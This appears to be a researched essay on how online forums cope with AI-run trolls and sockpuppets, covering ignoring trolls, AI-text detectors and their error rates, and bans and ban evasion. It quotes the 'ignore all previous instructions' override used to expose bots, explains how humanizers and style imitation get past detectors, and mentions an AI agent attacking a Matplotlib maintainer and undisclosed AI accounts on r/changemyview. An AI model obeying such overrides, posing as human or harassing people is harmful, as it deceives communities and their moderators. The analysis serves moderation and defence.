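In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (2018), Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues asked whether a community under attack should ignore the attackers or fight back. They searched 40 months of Reddit data, covering 36,000 subreddits, and found 1,809 cases where a hostile post in one subreddit linked to a discussion in another and sent a wave of members there. The attackers left most of the defenders alone and ganged up on a few. Over the next month, the defenders made a smaller share of their comments in the attacked community, and the attackers made a larger share of theirs there.

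Some communities did better, meaning their defenders became more active afterwards. These defenders had replied to the attackers more often, and with slightly angrier words than the attackers used. Kumar and colleagues concluded that a fierce defence may work better than ignoring. However, the defenders chose for themselves whether to fight or stay quiet, and people who care a lot about a community are probably more likely both to argue for it and to keep posting in it. This could produce the whole pattern. The researchers also measured success by how much people posted, so a subreddit full of quarrels would count as a success.

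### Silence against software

Ignoring trolls reduces their reward, and it used to work partly because trolling took considerable effort. If members leave 99 of every 100 provocations unanswered, a person who spends five minutes on each post has to work more than eight hours for one reaction, which would discourage most people. An operator with a language model pays about 3.4 cents for the same reaction, and the software can alert him when it comes.

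Ignoring an AI troll may bore its operator if he runs it for the pleasure of watching people argue. But the software can keep posting after he loses interest, and he may leave it running because stopping it saves him almost nothing. Ignoring the posts also can't discourage an operator who isn't watching, and the operator of the agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer said he hadn't even read its article.

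Leaving 99 in 100 provocations unanswered is also hard, because it takes only one member to reply. If a forum has 200 active members and each independently has a 1% chance of answering a given provocation, only 13% of provocations will go unanswered. To reach 99%, each member would have to answer only about one in 20,000. An operator can also vary the provocation until it touches on something a member is sensitive about.

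*Searching for Safety Online* (Herring, Job-Sluder and colleagues, 2002) describes a forum of about this size. A feminist magazine's discussion site had more than 4,000 members, about 200 of them active, when a man the paper calls Kent arrived in early 2000. He attacked feminism in dozens of posts while claiming to want a sincere debate. The members all agreed that he was a problem, but not on what to do. Some argued with him, some shunned him and some asked the administrators to ban him. In eight days they wrote more than 80 posts in a thread about his behaviour, which gave him plenty of attention. Working alone and typing by hand, he disrupted the forum for nearly two months before the administrators adopted a new policy and banned him.

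Replying to a bot is usually worse than ignoring it. The League of Legends cards worked on people who could feel sorry, and the defenders on Reddit were arguing with people who had limited time. If ten members each spend five minutes answering a generated post, they lose 50 minutes, and the operator can reply to all ten for about a third of a cent. Even against human opponents, people who spoke up alone against hate reduced it only temporarily, and their effect faded when the toxic posts kept coming, according to *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (2025), a review of the evidence.

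Many attackers don't need a reply, including the spammer on Mastodon, the vote manipulators at Digg and anyone who files false reports. A saboteur who wants the regulars to stop posting largely succeeds if everyone goes quiet to avoid feeding the trolls.

Ignoring trolls can also leave a false impression of agreement unchallenged. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, point out that a large volume of posts makes readers think there is a consensus. If every regular ignores a handful of sockpuppets, a newcomer sees the sockpuppets' complaints and no defence. One calm reply, written for readers and with no follow-up, would at least show that people disagree. It is hard to say whether it would do more, because Hemphill and colleagues tested single replies but measured what the insulters did next, not the effect on the other readers such a reply might help.

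### Answering a bot to expose it

Some people reply to a suspected bot hoping to expose it. To answer a comment, an automated account has to pass the comment to its language model along with the operator's instructions, and the model may process a sentence in the comment as if it were one of those instructions. A member can exploit this by telling the account to ignore all previous instructions and do something harmless and absurd, such as supplying a recipe.

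Day and colleagues reproduce a widely shared screenshot in which this seems to work. An account that had been posting propaganda about the war in Ukraine, with a Russian flag as its picture, answers such a request with a cupcake recipe. They regard the tactic as a peaceful form of resistance because it publicly shows readers that the apparent agreement is fake without suppressing anyone's speech. If the account belongs to a person, they argue, that person is probably just confused and little harm is done.

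But the screenshot is unverified, as they acknowledge, and they didn't test how often the tactic works. They also warn that as models improve, an account that resists the request may convince people that it is human. Suppose half of the suspected accounts are bots and one bot in ten falls for the trick. An account that answers normally then still has a 47% chance of being a bot, barely less than the original 50%, so members who treat a normal answer as proof that the account is human are worse off than before they asked.

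A recipe isn't proof of a bot either, since a human troll might play along for fun. The request is also a reaction, and a troll reading the thread can enjoy it like any other. A mistake may do more harm on a small forum than Day and colleagues suppose, because a newcomer whose first conversation begins with a public accusation may not come back. They accept that the tactic is no substitute for action by whoever runs the site, and it is probably better for a suspicious member to report the account privately.

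### When to ignore, and when to remove

Ignoring trolls keeps most of its value against people who write their own posts and want to see someone get angry. It is also a good response to members who have lost their temper. In the CNN data, people whose post had just been flagged were most likely to be flagged again if they posted within five minutes, and the risk fell as they waited longer. A person who gets no reply has less reason to come straight back. Ignoring someone with a grudge is a gamble, and there is no reason to expect it to stop spammers, vote manipulators or unattended agents.

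It still makes sense not to argue with a suspected bot, mainly because this saves members time rather than because it deprives a troll of attention.

Quiet removal, where a moderator takes down a post without a public rebuke, denies the troll an argument, just as ignoring does. But an ignored post stays up, where it can set the tone for the next commenter or be mistaken for public opinion. Cheng and colleagues suggested hiding troll comments for this reason. The University of Sussex researchers want to take away the trolls' audience, but they advise managers not to ignore trolling completely, because members who follow the rules expect somebody to act.

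People who manage their own comment sections also seem to see a difference between deleting a hateful comment and ignoring it. Shim and Jhaver (2026), in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, asked 584 content creators how they would deal with one. The creators rated deleting as best for their emotional safety, followed by ignoring and then replying, although the researchers had expected replying to rank above ignoring. The creators also thought that deleting or replying would make a better impression on their audience than doing nothing. The survey asked about an imagined comment and didn't measure what happened to anyone's channel.

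Removing trolls' posts can bring complaints of censorship, and it takes volunteer time that ignoring them doesn't. Moderators first have to decide which posts are provocations and which are honest disagreement.

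## Can moderators tell generated text from human text?

Many moderators now try to work out whether a person wrote a post. Some judge by eye, and others paste the text into detection software. The best software does well on several hundred words of unedited text, and most people do much worse. But forum replies are often far shorter, and a campaign's operator can disguise generated text.

### What moderators look for

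In the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, Lloyd and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators of subreddits that restricted AI content. The interviews show in detail how these moderators judged posts by eye, but they are early evidence. Twelve moderators looked at the wording, such as stock phrases or repeated points. Six checked the account, for example to see whether a polished post sounded like the same person's replies. Four noticed when a post didn't fit their community's usual style, and four caught factual errors. A moderator of r/museum, an art subreddit, said that a 16th-century French painter nobody had heard of would make them suspicious.

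Checking for generated text is slow. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where experts answer questions about history, complained that moderators have to read a suspicious answer all the way through, while posting one takes moments. Moderators of r/explainlikeimfive sometimes watched an account for a while before deciding, because they didn't want to ban someone who hadn't used AI.

A moderator of r/news suspected that the team removed the obvious cases and missed many others. Most of the interviewees trusted their methods, but the study didn't test whether they were right. Moderators can easily become overconfident because they remember the accounts they caught and rarely hear about the ones they missed. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among users of the Discourse forum software, one site owner wrote that most if not all AI text is easy to detect just by reading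 it. But in early 2025, members of r/changemyview argued with the Zurich team's AI accounts without suspecting anything.

### How well people do in tests

Practice seems to make a large difference. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) notes that people in earlier studies often performed close to chance, especially if they rarely used language models. Its own readers, who used the models frequently, were right 87.6% of the time on about 9,000 examples. In a pilot for *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), only one of five readers did well, and that reader edited generated text every day. The researchers then recruited more people with that background to find the upper limit of human performance, so a volunteer who moderates a gardening forum would probably do much worse.

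Professional reading experience isn't enough to reliably tell generated text from human text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 application essays each, half of them generated. Given one essay of each kind, an officer would have rated the generated one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. The researchers treated labels from the detector GPTZero as correct, so a few of the officers' apparent mistakes may be GPTZero's.

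Asking the whole community may produce many false accusations. On r/RealOrAI, members vote on whether a post is AI-generated, and *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) compared their votes with verified answers for 285 posts. The members were right 72% of the time. They missed 24 of the 119 AI posts and labeled 55 of the 166 real posts, a third, as AI. A text forum might do better, since most of these posts were images and videos and people who visit that subreddit are looking for fakes, but it would have to do much better before its moderators could act on the votes.

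### How a detector works

The commercial detector Pangram is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes how Pangram's developers train it. They take texts that people wrote and have language models produce a close counterpart to each one. The two versions differ mainly in who wrote them, so the classifier has to learn the differences in style. Training adjusts its internal settings until the generated versions score high and the human ones score low.

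To reduce false accusations, the developers then run the classifier on more human writing, collect the texts it wrongly flags, and train it again with those included. They call this hard-negative mining. Pangram scores a long text segment by segment and combines the scores into an overall label.

Many free detectors measure how easily a language model can predict each next word, because generated text tends to be predictable. But plain prose by someone with a small vocabulary can be predictable too.

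Detection software scores a text and flags it as generated if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly flagged) but raises the miss rate (the share of generated texts that get through). *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector can't show evidence comparable to the copied passage that a plagiarism checker can show. Neither the moderator nor the accused member can therefore check the detector's verdict.

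### How accurate detectors are

Commercial detectors work very well on longer texts that nobody has tried to disguise. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including blogs, reviews and novels, and on generated counterparts. One detector, Pangram, wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of the generated ones. The researchers tuned each detector's threshold on the same passages they used to test it, so all the results look a little better than they would in practice.

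Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three AI-text detectors at their default settings, using versions available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages of about 500 words, while Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the texts that models had written from a short, plain request.

Epoch then showed the models five passages by one author and asked for a new passage in that style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The misses were concentrated in scientific writing, and Pangram missed only 4% of the imitated blog posts. An operator can copy five posts from any public forum in a minute, so moderators should expect imitation.

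A detector can miss most of the text a new model writes. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts and ran 400 rewrites from each through the detector Pangram. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that anyone can download. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. Pangram has since retired the version they tested, and the current one may detect more of Muse-Glimmer's text.

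Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to see what was going wrong. Detectors trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99% of the rewrites by Llama 4 but only 3.8% of those by its successor, Muse-Glimmer. The failures coincided with large shifts in vocabulary from one model to the next. Running 23 specialised detectors together caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts. An operator can switch models in an afternoon, and a moderator cannot know which one to expect.

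Operators can also use a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites generated text to get it past detectors. In Jabarian and Imas's test, a humanizer called StealthGPT made GPTZero miss around half of the texts or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all of them. A year later, in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tried a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, on rewritten abstracts, and both detectors missed at least 96% of them. The two studies used different humanizers, detector versions and kinds of text, so it is hard to say which difference mattered, but an operator needs only one humanizer that works.

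Forum posts are usually short, and the evidence on detecting generated text in short posts is mixed. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on passages of under 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts as generated, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Pangram missed few of the generated reviews and blog posts, while GPTZero missed up to a fifth. The test included only about 160 human passages of this length.

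*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which models imitated individual Reddit and Telegram users in messages that averaged about 140 characters. Given one generated and one human message, existing detectors rated the generated one more likely to be AI-generated 60% to 70% of the time, no better than the admissions officers. The comparison didn't include Pangram. Detectors that the researchers trained on such messages reached 97%, but fell to about 72% on posts from real bot accounts on Twitter.

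*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) proposes that a detector should return "not enough text" when it can't reach a reliable verdict. That would be less misleading than an unreliable verdict, although on a chat server it might be the result for nearly every message. In 2023, a moderator of r/WritingPrompts told Lloyd and colleagues that one tool had flagged every poem as AI-generated.

Early detectors had a reputation for wrongly flagging people who write in a second language, and some detectors still do. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic papers that non-native speakers of English had written before ChatGPT, and found false positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Isley and colleagues, however, found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones. The problem may also depend on the language.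 *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that text by non-native writers of Czech was less predictable than text by native writers, the opposite of the English pattern.

A volunteer who picks a free detector from a search page could therefore end up accusing everybody. A low false positive rate alone isn't enough to recommend a detector. Binoculars, which is also free, flagged almost none of the papers in Park and colleagues' test, but Nakajima and Mizuno found that it missed more than two-thirds of each model's rewrites.

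### Two forums that use detectors

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It first asked writers to disclose AI writing. According to the EA Forum (2026), this failed in two ways. Some people who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, added unnecessary disclosures. Others posted low-effort generated text with a disclosure claiming that they had edited it substantially and stood by it.

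On July 3, 2026, the forum replaced disclosure with automatic labels. Pangram scans each post, and the site either leaves it unlabeled or marks it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators chose broad bands so they wouldn't have to rely on Pangram being completely accurate, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would go unlabeled. A writer who disagrees with a label can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation.

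A wrong label does less harm than a wrong ban, because the post stays up and readers can judge it for themselves. The moderators reported that Pangram had been "remarkably accurate" when they used it privately to settle cases, but they gave no error counts, and they are unlikely to hear from authors whose undisclosed AI writing went undetected. Writers can see the label while a post is still a draft, which is considerate to honest members but also lets a determined operator reword the text until the label disappears.

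LessWrong, a related site about reasoning and AI, is stricter. It used to tell members who wrote with AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The site's staff admit that this amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on newcomers and very inconsistently on established members. Under the current rule, AI text must go in a visibly labelled block. This includes human writing that a model has substantially edited, but not writing where a model only made light edits or helped with research. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its AI detector, even those by established members. LessWrong's first policy page on AI text still has a note that first-time writers may not use any.

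The staff's reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. An author who is asked why they are so confident of a claim should not have to admit that a model wrote the sentence and that they don't quite believe it. This is a good reason for a rule about honest writing, but it has little to do with sabotage.

Members soon found a case where the rule was hard to apply. The AI researcher Neel Nanda dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose in his own style, and then edits the result. He read the rule as requiring a label on several of his most popular posts. The staff told him the posts were fine, and the site's detector had scored all of them at zero. In practice, the detector and the moderators' impressions seem to matter more than the rule's wording.

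A small forum could afford this kind of scanning. Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's average fee for a short passage at $0.0016 in 2025, so checking 100 short posts a day would cost about $5 a month. That is nearly five times the cost of generating them, but both sums are tiny, and wrong verdicts are a much bigger concern.

### How many of the accused are innocent?

A detector with a low false positive rate can still produce many false accusations if most posts are human. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts, 30 of them generated, and a detector catches 95% of generated posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It will flag about 28 generated posts and 10 human posts, so about a quarter of the flagged posts will be human.

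If p is the share of posts that are generated, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate, then the innocent share of the accused is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Per 1,000 posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 generated; catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 28.5 | 9.7 | 25% |
| Same detector, 90 generated | 85.5 | 9.1 | 10% |
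| Same detector, 3 generated | 2.9 | 10.0 | 78% |
| 30 generated by a new model; catches 20%, wrongly flags 1% | 6.0 | 9.7 | 62% |
| 30 generated; catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 28.5 | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 30 generated; voters as accurate as those on r/RealOrAI | 24 | 321 | 93% |

Thirty generated posts in a thousand is plausible. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) studied 51 subreddits from 2022 to 2024 and estimated, very conservatively, that generated text was marginal overall but reached 9% in some communities in some months. The 1% false positive rate may be too pessimistic for Pangram on long texts, but it is reasonable for short ones. Small tests can't rule it out. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, including Reddit posts, and neither flagged any of them. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1% would flag none of 200 human texts about 13%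 of the time.

People often confuse the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts that get flagged, with the share of flagged texts that are human-written. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the organiser of a small romance-book community describes checking over two million words. The organiser took Pangram's advertised false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human. If 30 of every 1,000 posts were generated, the chance would be about 1 in 300. That is still small, but if the false positive rate were 1%, a moderator who made the same mistake would think the risk of accusing an innocent member was 1% when it was 25%.

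Regular members are more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once than these figures suggest, because they post many times. Each applicant in Isley and colleagues' data submitted five essays. At its most cautious setting, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of the essays in the three admissions cycles before AI use became common, but 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants had at least one flagged essay. When the researchers also counted texts that Pangram labelled as mixed, the figure rose to between 6% and 12% of applicants. A label like "Partly AI-written" therefore calls for more caution than a label for fully generated text. If a detector wrongly flags one post in a thousand, and its errors are independent, a member with 500 posts has a 39% chance of at least one false flag.

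A second detector helps only up to a point. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero checked 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and classed 108 of them as human. A moderator who acts only when both detectors agree will accuse fewer innocent people but miss more generated posts. Their agreement isn't proof, because two detectors may make the same mistake about the same unusual writer.

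### False accusations on AskHistorians

In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026), Sarah Gilbert, a researcher who also moderates r/AskHistorians, reports that the subreddit's members increasingly accuse each other of being bots or using AI. The subreddit does have AI-powered bots, but Gilbert says they are rarely the ones accused. The targets are often real people with expertise, including a famous historian who had taken part for years.

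Gilbert reports that readers often mistake the writing of people with disabilities and people learning English, especially those from former Commonwealth countries, for AI output. She gives no counts, but her account fits the worry that readers mistake an unfamiliar style for a machine's. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing styles for AI.

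The moderators remove public accusations, but they make mistakes too. Gilbert says they have banned real people whom they took for bots and wrongly told others that they had used AI. Although the subreddit has an appeals system, she has watched people withdraw after a false accusation. An operator who wants to drive members away could exploit this by using a few sockpuppets to accuse the regulars of being bots, without generating anything sophisticated.

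A moderator who suspects a user can ask them privately first, which takes a few minutes and spares an innocent member a public accusation. The r/changemyview moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed in 2023 didn't rely on a detector alone and always tried to talk to the user. A denial proves little, however, because an operator's software can write a convincing one.

### A machine's style is not bad intent

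Even a perfect detector of generated text wouldn't pick out disruption campaigns, because it would flag sincere members who write with AI help and pass every insult that a troll typed by hand. It would have passed every post by Kent, who disrupted a feminist forum for nearly two months in 2000.

Many people now use AI for ordinary reasons. In Isley and colleagues' data, 56% of the applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as mainly generated. The program forbade generated essays, but these applicants were only trying to get a place on a course. One LessWrong member said they rely on Claude to turn their thoughts into "normal speak". They pointed to two of their comments in the same discussion, one written with Claude that had 13 upvotes and one written alone that had one. A moderator of r/AskHistorians told Lloyd and colleagues that it would be perfectly acceptable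 for an expert on German history to write an answer in German and have ChatGPT translate it.

A rule that allows this kind of help but bans generated posts is very hard to enforce with a detector. Karr and colleagues had a model improve the prose of human-written abstracts, and Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results. The model was allowed to do more than correct grammar, so a lighter edit might have been flagged less often. But after the humanizer rewrote the texts, the detectors flagged fewer than one in twenty. A member who openly polishes a post with AI is therefore more likely to be flagged than an operator who uses a humanizer to hide AI use.

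As more members use AI to write, a correct flag becomes weaker evidence of hostility. If 100 posts on a forum involve AI and a campaign operator wrote ten of them, a perfect detector flags all 100, including 90 from people who meant no harm. A forum may still want to label or ban AI text because its members came to talk to people, and a detector can help with that if the posts are long and the penalties mild. To stop a campaign, moderators have to look at what the accounts do, including patterns across several accounts, or use software that checks posts against the forum's rules. For example, a moderator could remove mrfr's advertisement from woof.group without knowing who or what wrote it.

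## Does banning still work when a new account is nearly free?

A ban removes one account, which has little effect on the person who ran it unless getting another is hard, slow or expensive. Most of the research that found bans effective studied people who had something to lose, such as an old account or a favourite meeting place. An operator with a hundred spare accounts is barely affected by losing one.

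### What a ban does

A ban stops an account from posting. It may also deter other people and show everyone what the community won't accept. *Shaping Pro and Anti-Social Behavior on Twitch Through Moderation and Example-Setting* (Seering, Kraut and Dabbish, 2017) looked for these wider effects in about 21 million chat messages from one week on Twitch, a video-streaming site. A channel's owner and their appointed moderators can ban viewers, and everyone in the chat can see it happen. After a ban for one type of message, such as spam full of capital letters and symbols, other people posted less of that type.

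The researchers' two possible explanations are that viewers fear being banned themselves, or that they have fewer examples to copy once the message is gone. A ban can't deter an agent whose operator isn't watching, but removing its posts quickly may still keep human members from imitating them.

Which kinds of ban a community can use depends on who runs the server:

| Kind of ban | How it works | Subreddit moderators | Independent forum |
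|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The account can no longer post | Yes | Yes |
| Shadowban | The account can post, but nobody else sees it | Partly, with a rule that silently removes its posts | Yes, if the forum software allows it |
| Address block | The server refuses a network address | No | Yes |
| Device block | The site recognises a phone or browser and refuses it | No | Only with extra software |

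*Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) points out that subreddit moderators can't see network addresses. They depend on Reddit for anything that requires such data. For example, they can switch on Reddit's spam filter, which uses signals such as an account's karma and verification, and choose how much it catches.

With a shadowban, the operator doesn't know he needs a new account, so an unattended agent might go on posting to nobody for weeks. But a careful operator can easily have his software open each thread without logging in and check whether the post is there. For a genuine member, a mistaken shadowban may be worse than an ordinary ban, because they think everyone is ignoring them and don't know there is anything to appeal.

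Blocking an IP address can lock out uninvolved people, since people in the same place often share one. Blocks are also easy to evade, because vendors of fake accounts route their customers' traffic through mobile networks to disguise its origin, according to the University of Cambridge. A forum that blocks one of these mobile addresses may lock out real members on the same network.

### When Reddit closed hateful communities

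The best-known evidence that bans work comes from 2015, when Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, where members posted pictures of overweight people to ridicule them, and a smaller racist subreddit. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) followed 22,211 users of the first and 3,347 of the second. It matched each of them with a user of similar subreddits that stayed open, based on account age, number of posts and karma. It subtracted any change in the matched group from the change among the affected users, so that a sitewide trend wouldn't count as an effect of the closure.

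After the closure, 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate accounts stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of the matched accounts. The difference was smaller for the racist subreddit, at 19% against 16%, but more of its users deleted their accounts. To measure hate speech among those who stayed, the researchers used lists of 18 and 23 words typical of the two subreddits. The gap in the use of these words between the affected users and their matches shrank by 91% and 81%, respectively. The words did not become significantly more common in the subreddits that the users moved to.

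Some of that drop is probably automatic. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) object in *Can hate speech be banned online?* that earlier studies counted what people had written in the subreddits before they were closed. Someone who used slurs only in r/fatpeoplehate would appear to have cut their use of slurs by 100%, even if their behavior elsewhere didn't change.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko studied a larger closure in June 2020, when Reddit shut about 2,000 subreddits, and left out everything posted inside them. Elsewhere on the site, the affected users' comments contained about 20% fewer slurs than before, relative to other users. This held even when they compared people in the same discussion. The most active users of the closed subreddits didn't leave, and they commented about 10% more on the rest of Reddit. A 20% fall is a real improvement, but much smaller than a fall of 80% or 90%.

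*The Great Ban* (2024) examined the same closure and found that 15.6% of affected users left Reddit. Many of them might have left anyway, since 10% to 16% of the matched accounts in the 2015 study also stopped posting. The users who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but about 5% of users became over 70% more toxic, perhaps out of resentment.

Other studies found no improvement. *To Act or React* (2019) reports that members of closed subreddits moved to other hateful ones and were just as offensive there. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) examined two closed communities that regrouped on outside sites. Users who were active on both those sites and Reddit became more antisocial on Reddit afterwards, and more so than users who were active only on Reddit.

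Little of this applies directly to a small forum, because Reddit closed meeting places without banning their members. It also controlled the whole site, so it could close copycats such as r/fatpeoplehate2 before they grew. A gardening forum that bans a troll leaves open the place where he meets his friends, and he may have no other reason to behave well on the forum.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues also warn that they can't tell whether the people behind the inactive accounts really left. They counted accounts, so a user who abandoned one and opened another would look like someone who had left. Such a count becomes less reliable as accounts get easier to open.

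A small forum has an advantage over Reddit because it can count a troll's departure as a success wherever he goes. Its volunteers are relieved of him, even if his move is bad for the internet as a whole. Neuroscience News' *Users Banned From Social Platforms Go Elsewhere With Increased Toxicity* describes research that traced people banned from Reddit or Twitter to the more lightly moderated sites Gab and Parler. They posted more there, and more toxically, although to a potentially smaller audience.

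### Bans on individual people

Wikipedia publishes a log of every block, which makes it one of the few places where outsiders can study bans on individuals. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 editors after their first temporary block for offences such as personal attacks or repeatedly undoing other editors' changes. The median block on Wikipedia lasts one day.

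Moderators blocked 15.4% of the blocked editors again within a week, and 38.5% within six months. About 30% stopped taking part in discussions within six months, a third of them during the block. Some would have left without a block, since people in a bitter argument often get fed up and leave. But editors were more likely to leave in the month of a block than in later months.

Longer blocks drove more people away without making the rest less likely to reoffend. Fairness seemed to matter more than length. Editors reoffended more often if they considered their block unfair, and less often if they admitted their mistake and apologised. When a moderator shortened a block after an appeal, the editor was much less likely to reoffend, though moderators presumably shortened blocks for the people who seemed most sincere.

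These results concern real members who lost their temper. The researchers required at least a month of activity and eight comments before the block, and they excluded accounts that existed only to disrupt because they thought such accounts had no reason to reform. A campaign's sockpuppets have no reason to reform either.

### How banned people come back

Evading a ban doesn't take much skill. In *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), a study of how children get around age checks, a 13-year-old says that after TikTok banned her account, she made a new one and said she was 16. She also describes losing an account when she already had a spare.

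Niverthi and colleagues conducted the first large study of ban evasion. They searched groups of accounts that Wikipedia's moderators had linked to a single operator for a banned account and another opened after the ban. They took only the first such pair from each group, which gave them 8,551 pairs.

The new account typically appeared about five days after the ban. It lasted a median of three and a half days and made six edits before moderators banned it too, compared with 18 days and 15 edits for its predecessor. The two accounts' usernames were somewhat more alike than those of unrelated offenders, and the accounts used more of the same words. Both accounts had edited 12% of the pages that either had edited, compared with 0.01% for unrelated accounts.

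In 31.8% of the pairs, the new account lasted longer than the old one. The operators of these accounts swore less than before, wrote more impersonally and chose names that were less like their old ones. But they kept their interests, and returned to the same pages slightly more than the operators who were caught sooner.

The researchers trained programs to use these patterns at three stages:

| Task | How often the program rated the evader higher |
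|---|---|
| Predict whether someone just banned will return | 78% |
| Distinguish an evader from an honest newcomer after three edits | 85% |
| Distinguish an evader from an unrelated offender at the next ban | 90% |

Each percentage is the chance that the program, given one account of each kind, would rate the evader's account as the more likely evader. Given an account already known to belong to an evader, the program ranked the correct predecessor among its top five of about 50 candidates 99% of the time.

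A program that scores 85% could still flag mostly innocent accounts. It could, for example, catch two-thirds of evaders while flagging 15% of honest newcomers. If one newcomer in 20 is an evader, four-fifths of the flagged accounts would then be innocent. Niverthi and colleagues say that such a program should only assist moderators, who shouldn't punish anyone on suspicion alone.

The data also include only people whom Wikipedia caught, presumably often because they resembled somebody it had already banned. Operators who disguised themselves well would be missing, and there could be many of them. Niverthi and colleagues cite a 2020 figure from Reddit that its moderators identified only 10% of evaders.

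### What a language model can disguise

Niverthi and colleagues left usernames out of their detection programs because they are easy to change, but kept writing style because disguising it takes mental effort. Relying on style was reasonable when they collected their data in March 2021, but an operator can now tell a model to write as a retired teacher on one account and an impatient student on the next. The most successful evaders on Wikipedia also had to restrain their own language, which an operator using a model doesn't need to do because models write politely by default.

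Timing is easy to disguise too. Software can wait a month before using a new account, or the operator can open twenty accounts before the first ban. Niverthi and colleagues' method wouldn't link any of those twenty to a banned account, because it counts only accounts opened after the ban.

The operator's purpose is harder to hide. Someone advertising a website has to mention it eventually, and someone with a grudge against a moderator has to attack that moderator. This is probably why even the evaders who lasted longest went back to the same pages.

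But shared interests are much weaker evidence on a small forum than on Wikipedia. Two strangers rarely edit the same few pages out of millions, while nearly everyone on a forum with 20 active threads posts in the same ones. Moderators there need something more specific, such as the same unusual link or the same complaint about the same person. Even then, two members may sincerely have the same complaint.

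### When an attack stops paying

If moderators can't keep an operator out, they may still be able to make his accounts unprofitable. Suppose an account costs C, each post that stays up is worth v to the operator, and n posts stay up before moderators ban the account. The operator gains n × v and spends C. The cost of generating the text is small enough to ignore. The attack pays as long as:

C < n × v

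If an account costs $0.30 and each post is worth $0.05 to the operator, he breaks even at six posts. He loses $0.05 if moderators ban the account after five posts and makes $0.70 if they ban it after twenty.

Both figures are close to market prices. The text-message check is often the most expensive part of opening an account, and The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that vendors typically charge less than 30 cents to get past it. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called these costs "absolutely trivial". The five-cent figure comes from a 2022 study cited by the University of Cambridge, in which about €10 bought 200 fake comments. Those comments were on large social networks, and a comment that only 50 hobbyists will read is probably worth less to a buyer.

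The University of Cambridge's price index, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), collects prices from several vendors every day and gives more weight to vendors with more verifications for sale. COTSI's *Methodology* puts a typical verification at around 50 cents, but prices vary widely by platform and country. The break-even points below are based on averages the university published in December 2025 and are rounded up to whole posts.

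| Where the account is | Price of verification | Posts at 5 cents each | Posts at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 | 2 | 10 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 | 6 | 26 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 | 18 | 89 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 | 21 | 102 |
| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 | 65 | 324 |
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 | 99 | 493 |

A site can also raise the price of an account by rejecting suspicious phone numbers. The Cambridge researchers had a 21% success rate with one vendor's numbers on Facebook. At that rate, a buyer who pays 26 cents per attempt, even when it fails, spends about $1.24 for each working account and needs 25 posts to recover the cost instead of six.

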